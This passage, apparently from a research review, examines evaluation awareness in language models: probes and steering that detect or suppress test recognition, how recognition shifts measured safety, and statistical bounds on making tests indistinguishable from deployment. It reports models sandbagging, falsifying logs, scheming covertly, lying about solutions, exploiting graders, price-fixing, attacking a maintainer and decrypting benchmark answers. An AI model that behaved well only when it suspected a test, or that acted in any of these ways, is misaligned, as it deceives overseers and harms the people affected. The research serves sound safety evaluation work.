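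Devbunova concludes that this second probe learned the real difference between testing and use, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence against the standard probe. The conversational test items are all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, MuTual, and they need not contain any sign of a test. The probe labels 100% of them as tests, so it may have learned to recognise MuTual, much as Fomin's classifier could recognise the dataset an attack came from. It may also have learned the style of the model that rewrote the user requests. Testing the probe on a dataset and a rewriter left out of its training would help to determine what it learned.

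The 94.5% is also debatable as an error rate, because a user request recast as a question with four lettered options does look like a test, and a person might well label it as one. The figure shows that the probe can't separate format from purpose, but not that the model is wrong to treat format as a clue.

A further problem with comparing models by their probe scores is that the result can depend on how the prompts are worded. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing a test and six of announcing real use, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped the same task text in each. On four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair. Two published studies disagree about whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and both results fall within this range.

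The choice of model explained only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Using more test items would barely help, because most of the problem is that the models' ranking changes with the wording. Averaging over many wordings helps much more. The results cover small models and concern the reliability of the probe. They don't establish whether models represent being tested.

### Harmful requests that don't register as tests

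Devbunova also ran both probes on all 520 AdvBench items and 400 from HarmBench, and neither probe labelled any of them as a test. Since most models refuse these items, a model can apparently recognise an attack without recognising a test.

The zero alone is not strong evidence for this. Both probes were trained to recognise tests from exam questions and, in one case, snippets of dialogue, so they may not detect other kinds of test. According to Devbunova, the 2025 probing study found the opposite, with its probes consistently flagging safety benchmarks as tests.

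The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained gives better evidence. It puts the sign "§" in its answer when it classifies a prompt as a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional company whose models behave this way, then on answers edited to keep the sign but remove any discussion of being tested from the reasoning. The sign therefore shows recognition during an ordinary answer, without anyone asking the model whether it is being tested, a question that could itself prompt the recognition.

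The sign appeared in only 2.6% of answers to StrongREJECT, compared with 5.0% for HarmBench. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3%, so the low rates aren't due to an inability to use the sign on harmful requests. When the prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell to zero.

The sign mostly tracks exam-like formats, so it probably misses many cases in which the model recognises that someone intends to evaluate it. These cases are concentrated in safety tests. The sign also fails for agents, as it appeared in almost no Agentic Misalignment scenarios even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. Its absence there therefore doesn't indicate whether the model recognised a test.

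The 2.6% for StrongREJECT is far below the 74% to 98% for the models that Li and colleagues asked. The models differ, and the larger ones may recognise more, but the methods also measure different things. A model may be able to work out, when asked, that a request probably comes from a benchmark, and still answer the same request without considering where it came from. Recognition during the answer is the relevant measure for explaining a refusal.

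The evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a separate study that found models more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. Still, models probably refuse the bare items in AdvBench and HarmBench mainly because the items look like attacks. If so, making them look less like a benchmark would do little to remove the fingerprint that matters most, and milder wording wouldn't help much with an agent scenario that looks staged.

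### One ability or several

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, argue that different measurements of evaluation awareness capture different abilities. They tested 37 open models, up to 32 billion parameters, on 500 chat transcripts from Needham's collection. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, about as much as making it ten or more times larger.

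Much of this skill depended on format. The best score on Devbunova's four groups was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 on the chat transcripts to 0.491 on these groups, no better than guessing.

Nayan and colleagues then compared six measurements across the models, including the ability to identify tests when asked, the same ability with format controlled, and the strength of a probe signal. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at identifying tests tended to react less to how a harmful request was framed. The ability to identify tests in chat transcripts correlated at −0.18 with the format-controlled version and −0.11 with the probe signal.

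Low correlations are what one would expect if these were separate abilities, but noisy measurements of a single ability would produce them too. As a rule of thumb,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Noël estimates the reliability of a probe score based on one wording at 0.018. Even if the true correlation were 1 and the other measurement were perfect, the observed correlation would be about √0.018, or 0.13. That estimate comes from four similar models, and reliability should be higher across 37 varied models. Even so, the correlations with the probe signal are weak evidence for separate abilities until someone measures them again with probes averaged over many wordings. The drop when format is controlled is better evidence, because the same models do two versions of the same task.

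Heidari and colleagues compared probe results with verbalised awareness prompt by prompt rather than across models. In six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer separated real conversations from items in MASK, a test of honesty, with a score above 0.7. A judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to MASK. The correlation between probe score and judge score was below 0.19 in every model.

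That ceiling is less striking given that about 94% of answers get the same judge score, so even a probe that ranked every flagged prompt above every other would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. The comparison with chance is more informative, because in four of the six models the probe's best correlation was lower than that of a random direction. However, pushing the activations towards "test" made models mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, but it doesn't predict which prompts will lead the model to mention a test.

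Anthropic measured both kinds of awareness in Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A web summary of the system card, *Evaluation Awareness*, gives the shares of turns in its behavioural tests:

| Awareness found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear from the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the output only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model's output mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and its activations clearly indicated awareness in only about a quarter of those. The activations indicated awareness in 6.8% of turns, and the output mentioned a test in about one in 23 of those. Each method missed most of what the other found, so even their combined count may be too low.

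Donnelly and colleagues used the "§" sign as a known answer to check how well internal methods work. They tried ten probes, a method that translates activations into likely words, and a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about activations. The best version of each had a median score of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively over four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance. On one set, none was clearly better than chance.

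A few high scores were due to the wording of the prompts. In one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.973. Donnelly and colleagues built all their detectors on the original model, before it learned to use the sign, so training may have changed the activations enough to make the task harder. But the model relied on fairly obvious cues, and subtler recognition in a frontier model could be even harder to detect.

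Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some transcripts of Mythos 5.1, mostly from an early version, as concerning. Anthropic then examined them with a tool that turns the model's activations into written descriptions. In some transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model took the setting to be a fake one meant to test whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. In others, it apparently recognised a test and behaved well without mentioning the test. Because Anthropic selected these transcripts for concerning behaviour, they can't show how common either pattern is.

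## How recognition changes measured safety, and in which direction

Recognising a test affects a model's safety score only if the model then behaves differently. Let *S* be the model's safety score, as before, and *S*₀ the score it would get on the same items if it took them for real use. The effect of recognition is *S* − *S*₀, which is positive when the test makes the model look safer than it is and negative when the test makes it look less safe.

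Nobody can observe *S*₀ directly, so researchers estimate it in various ways, and their results disagree on whether recognition raises or lowers measured safety. In experiments on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several browser agents, recognition raised it. But when OpenAI compared tests with real use in November 2026, all six models did worse in the tests. The direction seems to depend partly on what a model infers the test is for.

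Recognizing a test could plausibly raise or lower a model's measured safety. The essay *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* describes a misaligned model that pretends to be aligned whenever it notices a test, then misbehaves after release. This works only if the model notices every test, since any it missed could expose it. The essay also points out that an aligned model may not take a scenario seriously if it knows it isn't real, so its role-play may not show how it would really behave.

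Many of the experiments below involve no attacker. They test for misconduct, such as cheating or falsifying records, where the incentive comes from the task itself. Their results may not carry over to attack items, because detecting a planted instruction is grounds for refusing it whether or not the model recognizes the test.

### Runs that mention a test and runs that don't

The simplest method is to sort a model's runs by whether its reasoning mentions a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* did this for Qwen3-32B, using 55 harmful jailbreak-style requests from the FORTRESS set. The researchers chose the requests that produced the most mentions of testing and ran each one 500 times. A language model then sorted the runs by whether Qwen thought the user was testing its ability or its limits, meaning what it will refuse to do.

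| What the reasoning mentions | Runs | Refusals, all runs pooled | Refusals, each request counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| A test of ability | 2,863 | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| A test of limits | 3,008 | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| A test of both | 1,982 | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| A test, purpose unclear | 1,103 | 77.2% | 69.8% |

Pooling the four kinds of test gives a refusal rate of about 62%, 27 points higher than when the model mentioned no test. This difference does not isolate the effect of awareness, because a more blatant request may prompt both a refusal and a remark about testing.

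This error can be large. Suppose a model refuses a blatant request 90% of the time and mentions a test in 60% of runs. It refuses a milder request 20% of the time and mentions a test in 10% of runs. Suppose also that awareness has no effect on whether it refuses either request. With 100 runs of each, the model refuses in 56 of the 70 runs that mention a test (80%) and in 54 of the 130 that don't (42%). The 38-point difference comes entirely from the mix of requests.

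Counting each request equally removes part of this problem and, in the table, shrinks the difference between "a test of limits" and "no test" from 45 points to 35. But two runs of the same request can differ in other ways. If the model happens to treat the request as suspicious at the start of one run, it may become more likely both to mention a test and to refuse.

A scenario that tempts a model to misbehave can also make it more aware of being evaluated. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) describes a test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In the scenario, the model learns that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. Its reasoning showed more awareness of being evaluated as capability training went on, but this increase did not occur when the researchers reversed the rule so that a score below the threshold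 blocked deployment. A motive to misbehave apparently gives a model more reason to consider whether it is being watched.

Between a late stage of that training and the released o3, two of the scenarios changed as follows:

| Scenario | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging on questions | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |

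In both cases, the reasoning and the misconduct rose or fell together. If awareness simply made models behave well, misconduct would have fallen as the reasoning increased. The comparison is weak evidence about cause because the later training changed much else about the model. OpenAI also can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight in the log scenario or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

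Sorting runs by whether the model mentions a test doesn't work when models rarely mention tests. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most open models rarely do so in scenarios that tempt an agent to turn against its employer. Removing the system prompt's instructions about how the model should think eliminated awareness even in capable models. This is another way to estimate *S*₀, but those instructions may affect behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing.

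### Editing the reasoning

A better method keeps the item the same and edits what the model has written about it. The researcher takes a run in which the model remarks that it is probably being tested, removes the remark, and lets the model continue. If the model now misbehaves more often, the remark or the belief behind it was reducing the misbehavior.

OpenAI and Apollo Research removed models' reasoning about being tested in their 2025 study of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model isn't supposed to have. Covert behaviour then increased, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The study concerns misconduct rather than attacks, but it is evidence that recognising a test causes models to look safer.

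The same study trained models to reason about rules against deception before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* reports that deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%, but raises the possibility that the models had partly learned to behave well in tests. The models also wrote more often that they were being tested. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises AI safety research, reports a rise from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3.

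Even if all of the 4.5% of runs with written awareness would have been deceptive without it, the deception rate after training would be at most 0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9%, still well below 13%. If both sets of figures cover similar scenarios, written awareness therefore can't explain most of the improvement. Awareness that the model never wrote down could explain more.

*Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026) concluded that models appear safer on attack items when they say they are being tested. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, this work showed that the sentence mentioning the test caused the change in compliance in Kimi K2.5, a large open model from China. Comparing continuations sampled from just before and just after that sentence isolates its effect.

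The same design didn't work on Qwen3-32B. In 66% of the continuations that started before the sentence, Qwen wrote another remark of the same kind, often immediately. Earlier parts of the prompt and reasoning had apparently already made it likely to think it was being tested, so leaving out one sentence did not remove that belief. For such a model, estimates made by deleting remarks about testing will tend to understate the effect of recognition.

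So the researchers added remarks instead. For each of 52 requests, they took a run in which Qwen hadn't mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning with a short statement about being tested, and sampled 50 continuations. They compared eleven statements, five about ability and six about limits, with the neutral "The user is testing me."

Ten of the eleven statements moved behaviour in the predicted direction, towards compliance for tests of ability and towards refusal for tests of limits. The paper's results section gives the opposite signs, but it probably swaps compliance and refusal, because the discussion and the charts of refusal rates support the directions given here. Most shifts were modest, between about 1 and 13 points. In a direct comparison, a statement about following complex instructions produced 21.9 points more compliance than one about the model's ability to refuse.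 Another open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same overall pattern.

This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can change how a model responds to an attack. It doesn't measure the total effect of awareness, because it compares different beliefs about a test rather than a test with real use. The statements may also work partly as suggestions, since writing about its ability to refuse may make a model more likely to refuse, whether or not it believes it is being tested.

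### Steering the activations

Editing written reasoning can't reach recognition that the model keeps to itself. Activation steering tries to change it directly. Researchers take a probe's direction *v* and add a multiple of it to the model's activations while it answers:

*a*′ = *a* + *α* × *m* × *v̂*

Here *a* is the original activation, *v̂* is the direction *v* scaled to length 1, *m* is the average length of the activations, and *α* sets the strength. *v* points towards "test", so a negative *α* should make the model treat the input more like real use. Subtracting the safety score at a suitable negative *α* from the score at *α* = 0 gives an estimate of *S* − *S*₀.

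The best-known result is for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic found internal features that had grown stronger during training, including some it labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". When these features were suppressed, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the features, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

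On these figures, the original score of zero overstated the model's safety, but by a limited amount, since the model still behaved well in at least 91% of the steered runs. The real effect could be larger, because some suppressed versions still mentioned tests up to 40% of the time. It could also be smaller, because a feature that responds to suspicious content presumably helps a model notice fraud and manipulation in real use too. A model without it might misbehave more even if it had never thought about tests.

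This difficulty is worse for attack items. Aranguri and Bloom found that directions for suppressing awareness overlap with directions that represent the user's intent. Steering a model away from "test" may therefore also make the user seem less malicious, so if the model then refuses less, its earlier refusals were not necessarily caused by recognizing the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* cites another experiment, on a large open model, in which unrelated control directions could match the effect of those designed to suppress awareness. A drop in safety after steering is therefore hard to interpret without controls of the same strength.

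Steering can also change what kind of test the model infers. Steering Qwen3-32B towards "test" raised the share of its test remarks that concerned only ability from 28.9% to 57.0%, and lowered the share that concerned only limits from 43.9% to 19.4%. Without steering, Qwen complied in 57.3% of runs with ability-only remarks and 25.2% of runs with limits-only remarks. If those two rates had stayed the same, the change in the mix of remarks alone would have raised average compliance across these two groups of runs from about 38% to 49%. An evaluator might conclude that stronger awareness makes the model less safe, when steering had mainly changed the kind of test the model inferred.

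Strong steering can damage the output. Heidari and colleagues used strengths of up to 1 in either direction; at a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation. At some strengths and layers, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses. An evaluator who counted these as refusals would mistake damaged output for safe behavior.

Researchers also can't easily tell whether steering away from "test" has removed recognition. In the same experiments, it didn't consistently reduce mentions of testing, mostly because the models hardly mentioned tests to begin with. An unchanged safety score could therefore mean either that recognition had no effect or that the steering failed to remove recognition.

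### Telling the model about the test

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes much less work and can be done with any model, including those whose activations outsiders can't access. *WARP*, a study of agents that use web browsers, did this for indirect prompt injection. It covers six frontier models and four test sets, including AgentDojo and DoomArena, with 4,608 runs. On DoomArena, explicitly telling the agent that it was in an evaluation lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 points. Neutral text of the same length did not lower it, so the effect wasn't due to the longer prompt.

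This experiment is the most direct evidence that recognising a test can make a model look more resistant to planted instructions. But it increases awareness, so it doesn't answer the original question of how much awareness had already affected the score. Even without the added statement, the models, when asked, judged more than half of the runs on every test set to be evaluations.

Suppose half the DoomArena runs were already aware, the statement made the rest aware too, and awareness had the same effect in every run. Full awareness would then lower the attack success rate by about 22 points compared with no awareness, and the original rate would be about 11 points too low. If almost no runs were aware until someone asked, the original rate would be nearly right. The 10.9-point drop is therefore evidence that an explicit announcement raises measured safety, but it doesn't establish how large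 the error in the published score is.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar experiment on misconduct. The researcher placed Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, in a honeypot where it could take a forbidden shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

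The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. Because the tests were expensive, the author repeated only the most telling change from an earlier set of experiments. The figures therefore come from one honeypot and one added line, which is much more explicit than the cues a model would normally find. The author also changed the title, which had called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", after a reader raised doubts about that description in a comment.

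Fable 5.2's other results fit the idea that it spots honeypots without being told. On a larger set of honeypots, it cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, and its rate was close to zero in most environments. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with weak grading. It also lied about some of its solutions, claiming to have used different numbers from those in its code. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 seems to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

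If that is right, a set of honeypots would greatly overstate how much the model had improved. Alternatively, training may have taught Fable 5.2 to avoid the kinds of shortcut that honeypots usually offer, so that it behaves well in them without recognizing them as tests. The effect of the added line suggests that the model recognized that one honeypot as a test, but it can't show what happened in the others.

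Besides announcing a test, the line names "agent behaviour" as what the benchmark measures, which gives the model a good idea of how to pass. A line saying that the benchmark measured speed might have had no effect, or might have encouraged shortcuts. OpenAI's study from the same month separated announcing a test from stating its purpose.

### Six models in tests and in production

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in production, meaning real use. They looked at long tasks in which an agent encounters something that may matter for safety, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and must decide how to respond. For each test, they found production decisions that depended on a comparable distinction. The behavior gap is the difference in success rate between the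 two settings.

All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in production, some of them substantially less often. This is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, since a developer who relied on the tests would have underestimated the models' safety.

The largest gaps were in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Such a mistake could lower a score. For example, an agent cleaning up a server might see a warning that the next command will delete a customer's files. In real use, it would stop and ask, but in a test it may decide that the examiner wants to see whether it can finish the job despite distractions, and run the command.

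OpenAI had already seen mistakes of this kind. In its March post on metagaming, it noted that a model can correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should always follow instructions, when the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous ones. Such a model has evaluation awareness but lacks accurate objective awareness.

To test for cause, Hsu and Arnesen told the models different things about the tests. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective substantially raised the success rate, and stating an incorrect one substantially lowered it. Hsu and Arnesen conclude that awareness of a test doesn't necessarily change behaviour, and that beliefs about its objective may explain the gap.

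The first conclusion needs care because the model may already have worked out that it is in a test. Telling it so would then give it no new information, and its behaviour should stay the same however much awareness had already changed it. A small effect from the announcement is therefore compatible with a large value of *S* − *S*₀. Showing that awareness had no effect would require removing the awareness.

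The result for the objective is much stronger evidence, because the two statements moved behaviour in opposite directions. But telling an agent the correct objective also gives it a hint. If the prompt states that the test measures whether agents respect warnings, the agent will pay more attention to warnings, as it might after the same reminder in real use. Its higher score may therefore not be the score it would get if it believed the test was real use.

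The gap may also have a cause unrelated to awareness. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this evaluation-deployment mismatch: a model may take a test for real use and still behave differently in actual use, because the test doesn't represent the setting accurately. If *P* is the success rate in production, the gap has two parts:

*S* − *P* = (*S* − *S*₀) + (*S*₀ − *P*)

The first part is the effect of recognising the test, and the second is the mismatch. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of test decisions and 85% of production decisions. If *S*₀ is 82%, recognition accounts for 12 of the 15 points. If *S*₀ is 70%, recognition has no effect, and the whole gap exists because the test is harder than real work. Test writers tend to look for hard cases, so some mismatch would be unsurprising even between decisions that depend on the same distinction.

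The link between wrong objectives and larger gaps makes a pure mismatch less likely, but it comes from only six models. They may differ in other ways, such as how well they handle unusual situations. A weaker model might both misread the purpose of a test and do badly on it.

Hsu and Arnesen's study tested how agents respond to warnings and obstacles, so its result should not be used to correct attack success rates. In an attack test, the right behaviour is usually to refuse, and a model that recognises a test of its limits can easily guess that. In their tests, the right behaviour may be to stop, ask, or carry on with care, which is harder to guess just from knowing that it is a test.

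This difference could reconcile much of the evidence. Recognition should raise a safety score when the model can tell what a good answer looks like, and lower it when the model guesses wrong. Qwen's refusals fit this pattern, as does the drop in Fable 5.2's shortcuts after a line stating that behaviour was being measured. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and production directly, which would show how large it is for each model without assuming its direction in advance.

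### When nothing seems to be at stake

A model may also behave worse in a test because it infers that nobody can get hurt, as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* suggested for harmful requests. The newest examples of this come from agents.

In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 often justified misconduct by noting that the setting was a simulation. The model considered skipping payments to customers for this reason. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it under another name. Even after adjusting for its higher overall email volume, it sent coordination emails at more than twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8.

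If these justifications are sincere, the test overstates how badly the model would behave when running a real business. But a model that has already decided to fix prices may use whatever excuse is available, and in a real business it might find a different one. We can't tell from the transcripts which is true. Finding out would require a comparison in which the same model ran the same business with less reason to doubt that it was real.

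*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

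This counts against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, but doesn't rule it out, since a model that suspects a simulation may also doubt a statement that something in it is real. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay and more often said that they were being tested. They may have become safer or recognised the scenario, and comparing different models can't separate these explanations. The model itself was the attacker, so the replay measures misconduct rather than resistance to attacks.

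Recognition can even make the misconduct possible. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A model that took the question for an ordinary request would have had no reason to look for an answer key. Here, recognising a test of ability led to a higher score and worse behaviour, much as believing that a test measures ability made Qwen more willing to comply.

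### Awareness rates without effects

Developers publish far more about how often models recognise tests than about what difference it makes. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored 43% of the transcripts in its automated behavioural audit at 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists lower figures for the earlier models Opus 5.5 (36%), Mythos 5.1 (35%) and Opus 5 (32%).

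One model examines each transcript with tools that read the tested model's internal state, and a judge then scores the evidence. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. Lower scores include cases in which the model was aware of the test but nothing it did seemed to depend on that awareness. The share of all transcripts with awareness could therefore be higher than 43%.

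By this definition, awareness influenced something the model did in more than two-fifths of the audit. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no indication of the direction or size of the change. The influence may have been trivial, such as more careful wording, or it may have determined whether the model committed sabotage.

Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 5% of transcripts, and awareness could have changed the outcome only in the 43%. If awareness caused all the misconduct, the rate without awareness would be zero. If the observed 5% all lay outside the 43%, and awareness prevented misconduct in every one of the 43%, the rate without awareness would be 48%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the awareness score alone doesn't rule out either.

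The judge's rating also can't establish that recognizing a test changed the model's choice, because it is based on an interpretation of internal readouts, not an experiment. A model can represent a test just before a choice it would have made anyway.

Anthropic has sometimes withheld results when a model showed high awareness of being tested. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it did not report full results from scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. In a system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company explains that the model often said it was being tested and probably recognised many more of the scenarios without saying so, so the results couldn't be trusted to represent real behaviour. Withholding the results avoids a misleading score, but it also gives up the chance to learn how misleading the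 score was.

Anthropic could estimate how recognition affects Mythos 5.2's measured safety by rerunning the audit with the model's internal signs of test awareness suppressed, as it did for Sonnet 4.5. It would also need a third set of runs that suppresses unrelated features to the same degree, to separate the effect of lost awareness from general damage to the model. Reporting attack items separately from honeypots and other misconduct tests would then show whether recognition shifts measured safety in the same direction for each.

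## What it means for a test to be indistinguishable from deployment

Evaluators can estimate how a model would behave in real use by suppressing its awareness of tests, or by giving it attack items that it can't tell apart from the attacks it will meet after release. If the match were perfect, even a model that always suspected a test would get an accurate score, because it would suspect the same of real attacks.

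### Attacks should match attacks

Test writers often try to make an attack item look like ordinary use. They can't succeed completely, because an attack has to ask for something a harmless task doesn't. If they removed that difference too, the item would no longer be an attack, and a model that complied would be doing nothing wrong.

The right comparison is between test attacks and real attacks. A test is indistinguishable from deployment if nobody shown an input drawn at random from one of these two groups can guess better than chance which group it came from. By this definition, crude test items are realistic if real attackers write equally crude attacks as often as the test includes them, and a test made up entirely of subtle attacks can be as unrepresentative as one full of blatant ones.

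*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes a related distinction between tasks and environments. Some tasks may lead a model to consider whether it is being tested, even in deployment. If those tasks are equally common in the test and in deployment, this will happen about equally often in both, and the test is still reasonably representative. An almost empty file system makes the test less representative, because real users rarely have one.

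A test is indistinguishable from deployment if the model sees the same thing in both. *Deployment Awareness*, an essay on the limits of testing, writes what the model sees as *O* = Observe(*S*), where *S* is the scenario. Different scenarios can produce the same *O*, so an agent cannot distinguish a simulated bank from a real one if both return the same text.

### How far apart two sets of attacks are

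No real test set will match exactly, so it helps to measure how far off it is. The total variation distance between two groups of inputs is the largest difference in how common any one kind of input is in each. If *T* stands for test attacks and *D* for real attacks in deployment,

TV(*T*, *D*) = max over *A* of |*T*(*A*) − *D*(*A*)|

where *A* can be any set of inputs, and *T*(*A*) is the share of test attacks that fall in it. The distance is 0 if the two groups are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose, for example, that attacks come in three kinds, and that attacks of the same kind look alike in both settings:

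| Kind of attack | Share of test attacks | Share of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Openly worded request | 70% | 40% |
| Request inside a story | 20% | 25% |
| Request disguised as routine work | 10% | 35% |

Openly worded requests are 30 percentage points more common in the test than in deployment. No set of attacks differs by more, so the distance between the test and deployment is 0.30.

This distance limits how wrong the test can be about a model that sees only the input. Let *u*(*x*) be the probability that the model behaves unsafely on input *x*. The attack success rate is the average of *u*(*x*) over the attacks, so the difference between test and deployment is

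Σ (*T*(*x*) − *D*(*x*)) × *u*(*x*)

Since *u*(*x*) is between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the model is always unsafe on inputs that are more common in the test and never unsafe on the others. It then equals the total variation distance. In the opposite case, it equals minus that distance. Therefore

|rate in test − rate in deployment| ≤ TV(*T*, *D*)

In the example, a model with an attack success rate of 4% in the test can't have a rate above 34% in deployment.

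Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a version of this bound for a model that treats two kinds of input differently. The error is then at most the distance multiplied by the difference in the model's performance on the two kinds. If the model performs almost equally on both, even a very unrepresentative test gives nearly the right answer. For the same reason, a high detection rate did no harm in the earlier formula when resistance was also high.

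The bound covers only the differences that the distance measures, so the "input" has to include everything that could affect the model, such as the system prompt, the date, the available tools and any memory of earlier sessions. The real attacks also have to stay the same, but attackers may change their methods once they learn how a new model responds.

Small differences can add up when a model sees many inputs. Srivastava proves that if each input has a distance of τ, the distance over *m* independent inputs is at most 1 − (1 − τ)^*m*. For an agent that reads ten documents, a distance of 0.10 per document could grow to as much as 0.65. A distance of zero doesn't grow. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves this for the related problem of telling a tampered model from a clean one by its outputs. If the outputs have the same distribution, no judge can tell the models apart, however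 capable it is and however many samples it gets.

### What a classifier can show

Nobody can list the probability of every possible attack, so testers can't calculate the distance directly. They can, however, mix equal numbers of test attacks and real attacks and train a classifier to separate them. If the classifier labels the inputs in set *A* as tests, its accuracy is

½ *T*(*A*) + ½ (1 − *D*(*A*)) = ½ + ½ (*T*(*A*) − *D*(*A*))

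The best choice of *A* makes the last bracket equal to the total variation distance, so the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the distance. Srivastava proves the equivalent result for the lowest possible error. If the best possible accuracy is 55%, the distance is 0.10, and the attack success rates in test and deployment differ by at most 10 percentage points. That can still be a serious error, because a model that complied with 4% of the test attacks might comply with 14% of the real ones.

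The guarantee applies only to the best possible classifier. If a particular trained classifier gets 55%, this shows only that the distance is at least about 0.10, and it could be much larger because a stronger model may use differences that the classifier missed. In the study by Needham and colleagues, for example, people were better than any of the models at recognising chat tests, so a tester who relied on those models would have underestimated how recognisable the tests were. Because of sampling error, a measured accuracy of 55% on 400 inputs is also compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 60%.

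If a classifier can tell test items from deployment inputs, the two groups differ, but the difference may not affect how the model under test behaves. For instance, the classifier might spot test items by their date format, even though the model's refusals don't depend on dates.

An agent can also explore its environment, unlike a classifier that reads only the prompt. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* therefore rates such classifiers as weak evidence. They are an easy way to rule out obviously unrealistic tests, but when they can't tell a test from deployment, an agent still might. Letting the new model explore a real deployment would be more informative but risky, and the model might hide its ability to tell the difference.

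*Bounding eval awareness* proposes using trusted human experts instead. They would explore imitations of the test and of deployment, using language models, code and the internet, and try to tell which was which. The testers would also fine-tune the model itself to classify the transcripts, to catch clues that people overlook. If neither the experts nor the classifier could tell the test from deployment, that would be some evidence that an AI of roughly expert level couldn't either.

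This is a better test than a prompt classifier, but it has a limitation acknowledged in the proposal: a model might detect something in the text that people miss and use it to decide where to look next. The classifier receives only what the experts chose to explore, so it can't reproduce that search. The experts would also be expensive, and their failure would be little evidence about an AI well beyond human level.

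### Why a realistic attack still looks like a test

Even if the distance were zero, a model could have good reason to think that an attack was a test. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published estimate. Suppose that 1% of a model's inputs are tests, that half of the test inputs are attacks, and that 1 in 10,000 deployment inputs is an attack. For a million inputs, this gives:

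| | Test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Attacks | 5,000 | 99 |

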